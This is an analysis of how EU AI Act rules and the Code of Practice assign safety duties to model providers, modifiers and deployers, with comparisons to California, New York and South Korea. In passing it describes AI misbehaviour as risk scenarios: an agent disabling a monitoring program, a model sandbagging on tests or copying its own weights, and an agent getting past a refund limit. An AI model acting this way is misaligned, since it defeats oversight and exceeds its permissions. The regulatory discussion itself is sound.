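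The law could **regulate those who modify models**, requiring them to register, test the altered model, restore weakened safeguards or report incidents. A regulator could then act directly against a dangerous modification. But the regime would be much larger, covering individuals and start-ups as well as big companies. Small firms might leave the market or ignore the rules. Experts are scarce, so if thousands of firms had to produce *safety cases* (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given setting), the quality of those arguments would probably fall. Some firms would also lack the access to the model that they need to produce a safety case.

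**The law could make providers deal with modification in advance.** A provider could test what happens when someone fine-tunes its model, check who its customers are, and cut off those who train it on data about weapons. It could also leave a margin of safety for improvements that others are likely to make. This approach keeps the number of regulated firms small and builds on what several providers say they already do. But a provider cannot foresee every modification, and a cautious one may forbid harmless ones. Monitoring may mean storing customers' conversations for long periods. Many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models. A provider might also exploit a legal loophole by setting up a separate company to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids it to do itself.

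**One option is to rely on voluntary guidance and tort law.** Voluntary guidance needs no new legislation and lets officials try out a rule before making it compulsory. Tort law, which lets people sue those who carelessly harm them, can cover dangers that no legislator thought of. But the thousands of small firms concerned may never adopt the guidance. Victims would have to prove that a developer's carelessness caused the harm, with little information about how the model works. Courts also develop liability rules slowly. For the gravest risks, such as a pandemic, the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent because no company could pay for the damage.

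Williams and colleagues consider aviation as one precedent. A company that wants to make a major change to an existing aircraft type, such as fitting a new kind of engine, needs regulators to approve the change and its effects on the original design, but does not have to prove the whole aircraft safe again. For AI, this would mean that a modifier could rely on the provider's safety case and show only that its own change does not undermine it. The comparison is limited because aviation authorities know where aircraft are and who maintains them, while anyone can copy an open model and alter it in private.

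Williams and colleagues recommend guidance in any case, and rules that make providers account for likely modifications. They would add duties for modifiers only if harm continues despite these measures, and only for a few firms. The duties they sketch would apply to a firm that alters an already regulated model and either knowingly weakens its safeguards significantly or has other reason to believe that the risk may have become unacceptable. Such reasons include a warning from the provider and heavy use of computation. The firm would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable.

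This is a sensible order of priorities, but the test has a gap. A firm may damage a safeguard without knowing it or having any reason to suspect a problem. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. To close the gap, the provider would have to give its customers a way to check the safeguards after fine-tuning. The EU's threshold for modifiers is based mainly on how much computation they use.

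### Regulating models or uses

All three options start from the model, but many critics would start from its uses. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on large models, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. On this view, lawmakers should regulate the bomb rather than the motor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it applied strict standards to large models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

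Rules for specific uses of AI have practical advantages. A health regulator can ask how often a diagnostic tool misses a disease, a question that makes no sense for a word processor built on the same model. Many such regulators also already have authority over the firms involved. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined guidance from financial regulators and advisory bodies. The guidance creates no new statutory duties, but they judged that 15 of its 21 provisions had some force, because a supervisor is likely to question a bank that ignores its guidance.

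Rules on how AI is used work only when somebody can regulate the use. A person who gets help with a pathogen from a tutoring app is not using a regulated biology product, and banning biological attacks adds little because they are already illegal. Such rules also tend to take effect late, because an authority can usually punish a forbidden use only after it has happened, whereas a developer can test for a capability before release.

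Lawmakers nevertheless find uses easier to ban. Of 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. Legislators can describe a forbidden use in ordinary words, but they have no agreed measure of how much help with a weapon is too much.

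The game between the two firms adds a reason for caution when a provider argues for regulating uses. In both rows of the table where only the downstream firm has a floor, the provider earns more than it would without regulation. The argument may still be right, but the provider has a financial interest in making it.

The EU regulates both models and their uses, but for now its duties fall more on model providers, because most of its rules for high-risk uses do not yet apply.

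### What legislatures chose

Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

Nineteen provisions call for an assessment of systemic risk upstream, before a model's release, and 18 call for one downstream. Thirteen provisions require both and are included in each count. Another 31 cover the whole life of a system. These counts describe when the assessment takes place, and only 14 of the 19 upstream provisions make the provider carry it out. Across all stages, 46% of the provisions give the task to a public authority, and three give it to deployers.

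Rules on testing and verification are also evenly spread, with 43 of the 136 provisions for deployers and 40 for providers. Only six of the 136 are binding. Self-assessment is the most common method, and most provisions that include a safety test do not specify what counts as passing.

These counts are weak evidence of where a duty works best. They record how many provisions exist, so a vague recommendation counts as much as a strict rule. They also depend on which countries are included, because a government with no frontier developer on its territory will tend to regulate the banks, hospitals and platforms it can reach. Schwab and colleagues discuss the analyst Anton Leicht's view that such governments should concentrate on how people deploy AI, because they have little power over developers in the United States. His argument is about political leverage, so it would hold even if providers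 were the cheapest cost avoiders.

South Korea is the main exception outside the EU. Its AI Framework Act places binding duties on "AI business operators", which include both developers and deployers, and some of these duties depend on the computation used in training. Schwab and colleagues' detailed count treats Article 30 of the Act as a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but their summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. They state clearly that the Act, unlike the EU's rules, names no catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted duties for providers, but none of these bills had passed by the end of July.

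California and New York, which host frontier developers, have placed safety duties on those developers. A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies to models based on their size but requires much less.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Duties for downstream actors | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents | None | 1 January 2026 |
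| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety plan; report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | None | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act | AI business operators | Assess and manage risks | Yes, for deployers that count as operators | 22 January 2026 |

California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so it covers fewer models. The larger difference is in the duty itself. SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own plan and follow it, but sets no level of safety that a model must reach. In the terms of the game, the state makes the developer's own promise binding without setting a floor. This is useful if the promise is demanding, which the law leaves mostly to the developer.

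A duty on providers may also protect people in countries that have no such law. Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement about how much this happens. One view is that a provider can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the documents that EU law requires, so the benefit stays in Europe. The other is that following the EU's Code of Practice means changing the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view is more plausible for safeguards that a provider trains into a model than for filters or customer checks, which it can switch on or off by country.

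## What does EU law require of the provider of a systemic-risk model?

Under Article 55(1) of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (a *systemic-risk model* from here on) has four duties. It must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks that the model may pose;
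- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, and to national authorities where relevant;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Georgetown University technology policy centre CSET (2025) calls the Act "relatively vague" about how providers should do this. The preamble adds a little detail. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, providers should test a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", keep managing its risks afterwards, and cooperate with others along the value chain. The duties are the same whether the provider supplies the model on its own or inside a product.

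Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities. The provider's duties therefore also apply in the months before any deployer has access to the model. Later versions the provider makes from the same model belong to the same lifecycle, so releasing one under a new name does not restart the duties.

### The legal weight of the Code

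The Code turns these four duties into ten commitments. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories also have two advantages under the Commission's guidelines: the Commission will concentrate on checking whether they keep their commitments, and it may treat those commitments as a reason to reduce a fine.

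A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, still has all four duties. It must show compliance by other means, for instance with a gap analysis that compares its measures with those in the Code, so in practice the Code is a benchmark for these companies too. It can also expect more requests for information.

The Code states in its first objective that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Regulators will assume that a company is obeying the Act if it follows harmonised standards, the official technical standards for which the Code is a temporary substitute. CSET wrote that the Code also offers this "presumption of conformity", but the European Commission reserves it for harmonised standards. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory had followed the Code and still breached Article 55, although this would be awkward after it had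 called the Code adequate.

| Commitment | What the signatory undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Write, follow and update a general plan for managing systemic risk |
| 2. Risk identification | Find the systemic risks of each model and describe how they could lead to harm |
| 3. Risk analysis | Gather evidence, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm |
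| 4. Risk acceptance | Set criteria for acceptable risk and proceed only if the model meets them |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Reduce the risk from the model's behaviour and use |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access or release |
| 7. Model Reports | Explain to the AI Office why the risks of each model are acceptable |
| 8. Responsibility | Decide who manages systemic risk and give them the resources to do it |
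| 9. Serious incidents | Track, document and report them |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records and, where necessary, publish summaries |

Many of the measures must be at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond accepted best practice. The commitments therefore become stricter as research advances, and a provider cannot just repeat the tests it used in 2025.

### From the training plan to the acceptance test

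Suppose the developer at the start of the bank's value chain is planning a new model and calculates that training will take 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold. After notifying the Commission, it must approve its *Safety and Security Framework* within four weeks and at least two weeks before the model's release. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

The Framework sets out when the developer will run extra tests during training, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it will need at each level of risk. It also contains a forecast of when a future model is likely to pass the highest risk level the developer's models have reached. The developer must review the Framework at least once a year after the model's release, and sooner if there is reason to think the Framework no longer works.

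The developer also has to name the people responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this measure because it most needs clarification. The developer might fill the four roles as follows. The head of research manages the risks that the research creates. A chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors that work. An internal auditor checks whether the whole process is adequate, and a board committee oversees it.

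Next, the developer identifies the model's systemic risks and writes scenarios for them. These scenarios determine what the testers look for. In one, someone without laboratory training uses a tutoring app built on the model to find out why an attempt to grow a pathogen failed. In another, an office agent disables a monitoring program to finish a task.

Before testing the model, the developer collects information that does not depend on it, such as past incidents, expert opinion and the abilities of competing models. The tests must then bring out what the model can do. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires testers to be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario, and to give the model the tools it is likely to have in real products. Testers also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since a refusal can hide an ability.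 Their methods must reduce the chance that the model detects the test and deliberately underperforms. For most risks, the Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for an evaluation.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model. The developer can go without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. A broader exemption covers a model that resembles an earlier one.

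The developer uses all this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express the estimate as a number, a probability distribution or a verbal rating such as "moderate", so two companies' estimates may be hard to compare.

The acceptance test compares the model with *risk tiers*, levels that the Framework defines mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. Suppose one tier begins at a score of 60% on questions about failed laboratory work. The model scores 45% in the version meant for customers and 54% once testers remove its safety training and improve its tools. The developer uses a *safety margin* of 10 percentage points, in case the testers missed something or the model improves after the test. Since 54 + 10 is 64, the developer must treat the model as having reached the tier.

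These numbers are invented, and the Code sets none. The company chooses the test, the tiers and the margin, but must justify them to the AI Office. It may later update its Framework if it records how and why it did so and shows the AI Office the new version. CSET sees an important protection in companies setting the tiers beforehand, but slightly overstates it by saying they cannot adjust the tiers flexibly when a release is near. As under California's SB 53, the company largely sets its own limit, but the EU has more influence over how it tests the model against that limit.

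### When the risk is not acceptable

Measure 4.2 allows signatories to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must take appropriate action before proceeding, which can mean delaying or restricting the release, or withdrawing a model already on the market. The signatory must also add safeguards and then repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance test. The measure makes no exception for signatories whose competitors have already released a similar model.

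Samwald and colleagues list eight kinds of safety mitigation as examples:

1. filtering the training data;
2. monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out;
3. changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse;
4. giving access in stages, such as to vetted users first;
5. offering tools that help others reduce the risk;
6. techniques that give strong quantitative guarantees about behaviour;
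7. techniques for a safe environment for AI agents, such as ways to identify them;
8. newer methods, including ways to follow a model's reasoning or stop it from undermining its other safeguards.

A signatory may choose among these measures, but the ones it chooses must be robust enough to withstand people who try to get past them. The developer in the example might train the model to refuse detailed help with pathogens, add a filter, and give only vetted laboratories access to the full biology functions. It would then hire specialists to attack these safeguards. If the specialists still obtained the help, the developer could not release the model. If they failed, it could argue that the remaining risk was acceptable, though that argument depends on how well such safeguards work in practice.

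The developer must protect the model's weights against insiders and at least against an outside group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders can include the model itself, if it tries to copy its own weights out of the company's computers. The minimum requirement doesn't cover attackers working for a foreign state, but the developer must also protect against them if it expects them. The developer must encrypt the weights, keep a register of every copy, limit who can access them, and isolate the model while it runs.

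### Release and after

When the risk is acceptable, the developer explains why in detail in a *Model Report*. The report also includes the conditions under which this justification would fail and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. In addition, the AI Office receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so it can judge more than the scores.

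The report is due by the day of release. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code doesn't require the developer to wait for the AI Office's approval, so the first check by a regulator may come when the model is already in use. The Office can then ask for more information, as it first did in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

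The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this with good reason, because outside researchers and business customers cannot challenge a justification they have not seen.

After release, the developer must monitor the model. It can collect complaints, pay people who find flaws, or watch public forums for signs of misuse. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the developer may not retaliate against them and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

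If the model is involved in a serious incident, a deadline starts to run:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

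These periods begin when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The provider then updates its report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. But the periods may never begin if nobody tells the provider that its model was in the product that failed.

Incidents, changes in the model's abilities, and new tests that cast doubt on earlier results are all reasons to update the Model Report. For example, a developer that decides three months after release to let its model operate a computer by itself must complete a new assessment before offering that version. For its most capable models, the developer must normally send an update every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

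### What the Code asks providers to do about the rest of the chain

A provider could complete most of these steps without speaking to any customers. Seven provisions in the Code connect its work with what happens further down the value chain, but some are much firmer than others.

The testing rules put recital (b), on foreseeable software and computing power, into practice. For example, if a provider knows that firms already use similar models in agents that move money, and it cannot rule out the same use of its own model, its testers must give the model comparable tools rather than test it only in a chat window.

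In Recital (e), signatories "recognise the importance" of working with licensees, downstream modifiers and downstream providers, and accept that this may involve agreements to share information. The recital helps in interpreting the commitments but is not itself a commitment. A bank could cite it when asking for safety information, though a clause in its contract would give it a stronger basis for the request.

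Measure 5.1 links safeguards to how the provider releases the model. A provider that publishes the weights cannot rely on a filter on its own computers to show that its mitigations are robust. The measure also mentions tools that others can use to reduce risk. One such tool could be a set of test questions that a fine-tuning firm uses to check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. This would help because firms can damage a safeguard without noticing. But such tools are only one of the measure's eight examples, and a provider may choose others.

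Measure 7.3 requires the provider to explain in its Model Report the "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used and integrated". The provider might assume, for instance, that a person will approve every large payment. Once this assumption is in the report, the AI Office can ask what supports it and see which part of the argument fails if banks drop the approval step. Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that a material change in how firms use or integrate the model has undermined the case for accepting the risk. A general move from chatbots to agents that handle money might qualify, but one bank's new refund limit probably would not.

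Measure 9.1 requires signatories to make it easier for modifiers, downstream providers, users and others to report incidents, by telling them about any direct reporting channels, but it cannot oblige them to use those channels. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that the Act itself does not require deployers and firms that build systems to report a serious incident to the model's provider, even though deployers of high-risk systems must tell the provider of the system. Nor does it specifically require the model's provider to warn other customers. If the bank's agent found a way past its refund limit, the bank might not tell the model's provider. Even if the provider learned of the fault, it could report it to the AI Office and leave other banks exposed. Recital (e) favours sharing such information, but a clear duty to warn would be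 better.

Measure 10.1 requires a provider to be able to give the AI Office a detailed description of how AI systems integrate its model, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". This limit is realistic, because a provider can't describe systems it has never seen. It also means that a provider with a close view of its customers has more to document than one that publishes the weights and loses track of who uses them. The monitoring duty limits the advantage of knowing less, because the provider must gather relevant information about the model's effects, but it leaves the provider a wide choice of methods.

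### Which models and risks are outside the duty?

These requirements apply only to models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. Meyers and colleagues, whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, also criticize the computation threshold, because a small model trained on a larger one's outputs can gain much of the larger model's ability with far less computation. They also expect companies and regulators to spend their effort on counting operations, or on getting around the count, instead of on the danger itself.

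The European Commission partly closes the first gap by interpreting "model" broadly. If a provider condenses its own large model into a smaller one, this seems to count as a further stage in the same model's lifecycle, with the same duties. The gap remains when another company condenses the model.

The threshold can also include too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. As more models pass the threshold, more of them will be well behind the frontier. Their providers can contest the classification, but each case takes up the AI Office's time. The Commission should probably change the threshold, which it can do without a new act of Parliament.

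Meyers and colleagues also set out the arguments of the threshold's supporters, who reply that computation is objective, known early and open to outside checks. A capability test needs at least a partly trained model. Computation is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but falling below the threshold does not show that a model is safe to ignore.

A model can also fall outside these rules because it is not "general-purpose", even if it is dangerous within its field. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user can supply part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, while the larger ones are available only through an API with safety filters.

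Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these easier, namely designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They based these subjective ratings on the model's documentation, not on experiments. Other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world danger.

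Their legal argument is stronger. The Commission's guidelines indicate that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, and the guidelines list models built specifically for "physical systems" among their examples of models that are not general-purpose. Yet the Act's criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, which suggests that legislators had such models in mind. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, however, so it may never apply those criteria to models like ESM3.

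Under the guidelines, a model that fails the test can still, in exceptional cases, be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of distinct tasks. It is an open question whether many tasks within protein biology are enough.

Qureshi and colleagues also state that training the smallest ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the lower threshold, but this figure does not fit the model's size. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, that gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifteenth of the threshold. Unless the developer went through the data many times, the published figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, would fail the test on computation as well as on language.

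Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3.
- It could drop or loosen the language test in its guidelines.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that a model no longer has to be general-purpose before the Commission can designate it.
- The EU could use other laws, such as export controls, which do not currently list the weights of biological models.

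They prefer the first two options together, because the Commission can act alone and fairly quickly. An amendment would take longer but would remove the doubt about what "general-purpose" means. None of the four options would recall the copies of ESM3 already downloaded.

A company's duties for a powerful model that it keeps for its own research are also uncertain. The Act's definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, but a provider that plans a release has duties from the start of training.

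The Code reduces some commitments even for covered models. A model counts as *similarly safe or safer* for a given risk if it has no materially different risk scenario from an earlier "safe reference model", scores no higher on relevant quick tests, and has no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The provider then needs no outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the routine six-monthly updates. This is sensible for a minor new version, since qualified evaluators are scarce.

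The choice of reference model is the weak point. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Small improvements could also add up, because Samwald and colleagues let providers disregard minor capability increases that do not materially increase the risk. If each of five versions scored two points more than the one before and served as the reference for the next, the last would score eight points more than the first. A careful provider would keep comparing new versions with the original, but the Code does not expressly require this.

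The security commitment has a wider exemption, which covers any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But "inferior" is hard to apply when a model is weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous field, such as biology. Each time someone releases a more capable open model, more providers of closed models may be able to drop these protections.

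The security commitment ends when the provider publishes the weights, because they can no longer be stolen. The safety commitments continue, and the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. In practice, the provider has to deal with most of the risk before publication.

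## Who is responsible once others modify the model or build on it?

According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the provider of a systemic-risk model keeps its duties for that model when other firms build on it, unless the provider has explicitly excluded the EU market. The other firms may acquire duties too. EU law applies one test to how much computation they used to change the model and another to what the finished system is for. Some changes that matter a lot for safety, such as connecting a model to a payment system, may meet neither test.

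### What the provider must tell other firms

Providers of general-purpose models must give information to firms that intend to build those models into AI systems. Article 53(1)(b), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires this information to give the firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own legal obligations. Providers may protect their trade secrets. Only providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

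The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable-use policy and the licence;
- the release date and the methods of distribution;
- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the tools, infrastructure and instructions that a firm needs to integrate the model;
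- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider curated it.

The list does not mention the results of risk tests, the model's safeguards or known ways around them. Regulators can request the test results under another part of Article 53, but a customer would have to argue that it needs them to understand the model's limitations. This is a good argument, though the provider could reply that the details are confidential. The customer could then use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

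In the banking example, the software company is entitled to this information because it builds a system. The bank only uses the system, so it has to rely on what the software company passes on. The software company, in turn, may not learn how the financial-language firm modified the model. The original provider can describe only the model it released, and the financial-language firm has to document its changes for the software company only if the law treats it as a provider too.

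### The one-third rule

A firm that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only "in exceptional circumstances", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the July 2025 guidelines. The firm becomes a provider when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

*Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the one-third figure is an indicator of such a change. The Commission's FAQ treats this indicator almost as the rule. A firm far below one-third can therefore feel fairly safe, although the wording leaves the Commission some room to argue that a small modification with a drastic effect also counts.

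Suppose a provider trained the original model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a firm then fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, roughly 75 million words. The model has 100 billion active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for each token. At the usual six operations per parameter and token, the fine-tuning compares with the one-third line as follows:

Line: 5 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Fine-tuning: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 6 × 10^19 FLOP

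The fine-tuning would have to be about 280,000 times larger to make the firm a provider, which would mean training the model on about 28 trillion tokens.

If a firm neither knows nor can estimate how much computation went into the original model, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold as the cutoff instead, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models and 10^23 for other general-purpose models. In the example, the cutoff would then be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the true one, but the fine-tuning would still be about 56,000 times too small to reach it.

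The fallback is stricter than the ordinary rule for any model above the 10^25 threshold, so a customer planning very large modifications could be affected if the provider keeps the amount of training computation secret. Annex XII requires providers to tell customers the number of parameters, but not how much computation they used. A customer that also learns the amount of training data can estimate the computation from the two figures.

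For a firm that does cross the line, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes two levels of duty. The firm's documentation, training-data summary and copyright policy need to cover only its own modification. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the firm takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. (The overview gives the fallback figures as if they were the general rule, which they are not.)

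A company that modifies a model only for its own staff may escape these duties even above the line. Daniel Schnurr notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the Act's preamble exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. Its other conditions are vague, since a model that a bank uses for internal paperwork can gradually become essential to a service for customers. Schnurr wrote the analysis for the think tank CERRE, in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

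The Commission set the threshold high to support innovation. According to its FAQ, most fine-tuning and minor adaptation should not make a firm take on a provider's duties. Legal certainty is another reason. A firm can work out from its own records whether it is near the threshold, but might need months of tests to find out whether it had changed the model's systemic risk. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* quotes a statement in which the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen presented legal certainty as an aim of the guidelines as a whole.

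These are good reasons to spare the financial-language firm a full systemic-risk assessment. But a modification can do serious damage even if it uses little computation. The rule covers a company that continues training on a huge scale and may create a much more capable model, but not a company that weakens a model's refusals, by accident or on purpose, with a few hours of fine-tuning.

The duties also depend on who makes the change. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that the one-third threshold applies only to downstream firms. If the original provider did the same fine-tuning, all of its systemic-risk duties would apply to the modified model. But when the financial-language firm does it, no rule for models requires anyone to test the modified version before a bank uses it.

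### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

Article 25 deals with systems rather than models, and only with high-risk ones. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives three ways in which a distributor, deployer or other firm becomes the provider of such a system:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
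2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose the bank lets its customer-service agent assess who should get a loan. Since this use is on the high-risk list, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changed only a few lines of instructions. It must then meet the requirements for such systems, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, the formal check that the system complies. The software company is no longer the provider of that system.

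The bank will need help because it did not build the agent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, makes the software company's duty to cooperate more specific. Where relevant, the company must give the bank enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted technical access, such as for testing. These duties are subject to the protection of trade secrets, and they do not apply if the company had "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

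Like the other postponed rules for high-risk systems, Article 25 will apply to the listed uses from December 2027. For systems that fall under product-safety law, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

*Substantial modification* is the hardest of the three triggers to apply. The Act defines it as a change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate its own employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis. This is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the general-purpose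 model inside the tool with a newer version.

Schnurr points out that a vendor can choose how broadly to write the first assessment. If it assesses many possible changes in advance, its customers can make them later without a new assessment, whereas assessing only the narrowest use leaves more of the work to them.

Another of his examples shows how risk can change without any firm making a substantial modification. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates the risk of an operation, and System C uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm about the patient afterwards. System A's vendor improves it with data from more patients, a change planned for in its original assessment. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, so System C may perform worse even though it hasn't changed.

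Schnurr proposes that the AI Office publish criteria and worked examples, as EU regulators already do for medical software. He also suggests periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, though he warns about the cost. He lists replacing guardrails and altering filters among the changes that may matter. This approach suits safety better than the one-third rule for models because it depends on what a change does rather than how much computation it took, but it would apply only to high-risk systems.

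### What remains for the deployer

Article 26 sets lighter duties for a firm that uses a high-risk system without changing it. The firm must follow the instructions for use and put competent people in charge of oversight. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. An employer must inform its workers before using such a system at work.

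Deployers must monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to believe it endangers people even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and alert its provider (or distributor) and the authorities. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider first. A bank can meet the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial-services law.

Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover who might be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong.

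None of this requires a deployer to find out whether the underlying model could help build a weapon. Article 26 does not apply to the bank's original agent because that agent is not high-risk. The bank must still avoid prohibited uses and take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

### Why agents are the hard case

Suppose the software company gives the bank's agent a memory of past conversations, access to the payment system and permission to move up to €5,000 without approval. The agent can now cause losses that the model could not cause in a chat window. But the company has done no training, so the one-third rule does not apply, and moving money does not by itself make a system high-risk. The table applies both tests to this and other changes in the chain.

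| Change | Made by | New provider of the model? | New provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | Financial-language firm | No | No |
| Further training on more than 28 trillion tokens | Any other firm | Yes, with all systemic-risk duties | Not by itself |
| Adding memory and payment permissions | Software company | No | No |
| Putting the bank's logo on the customer-service agent | Bank | No | No, because the agent is not high-risk |
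| Using the agent to assess creditworthiness | Bank | No | Yes, from December 2027 |

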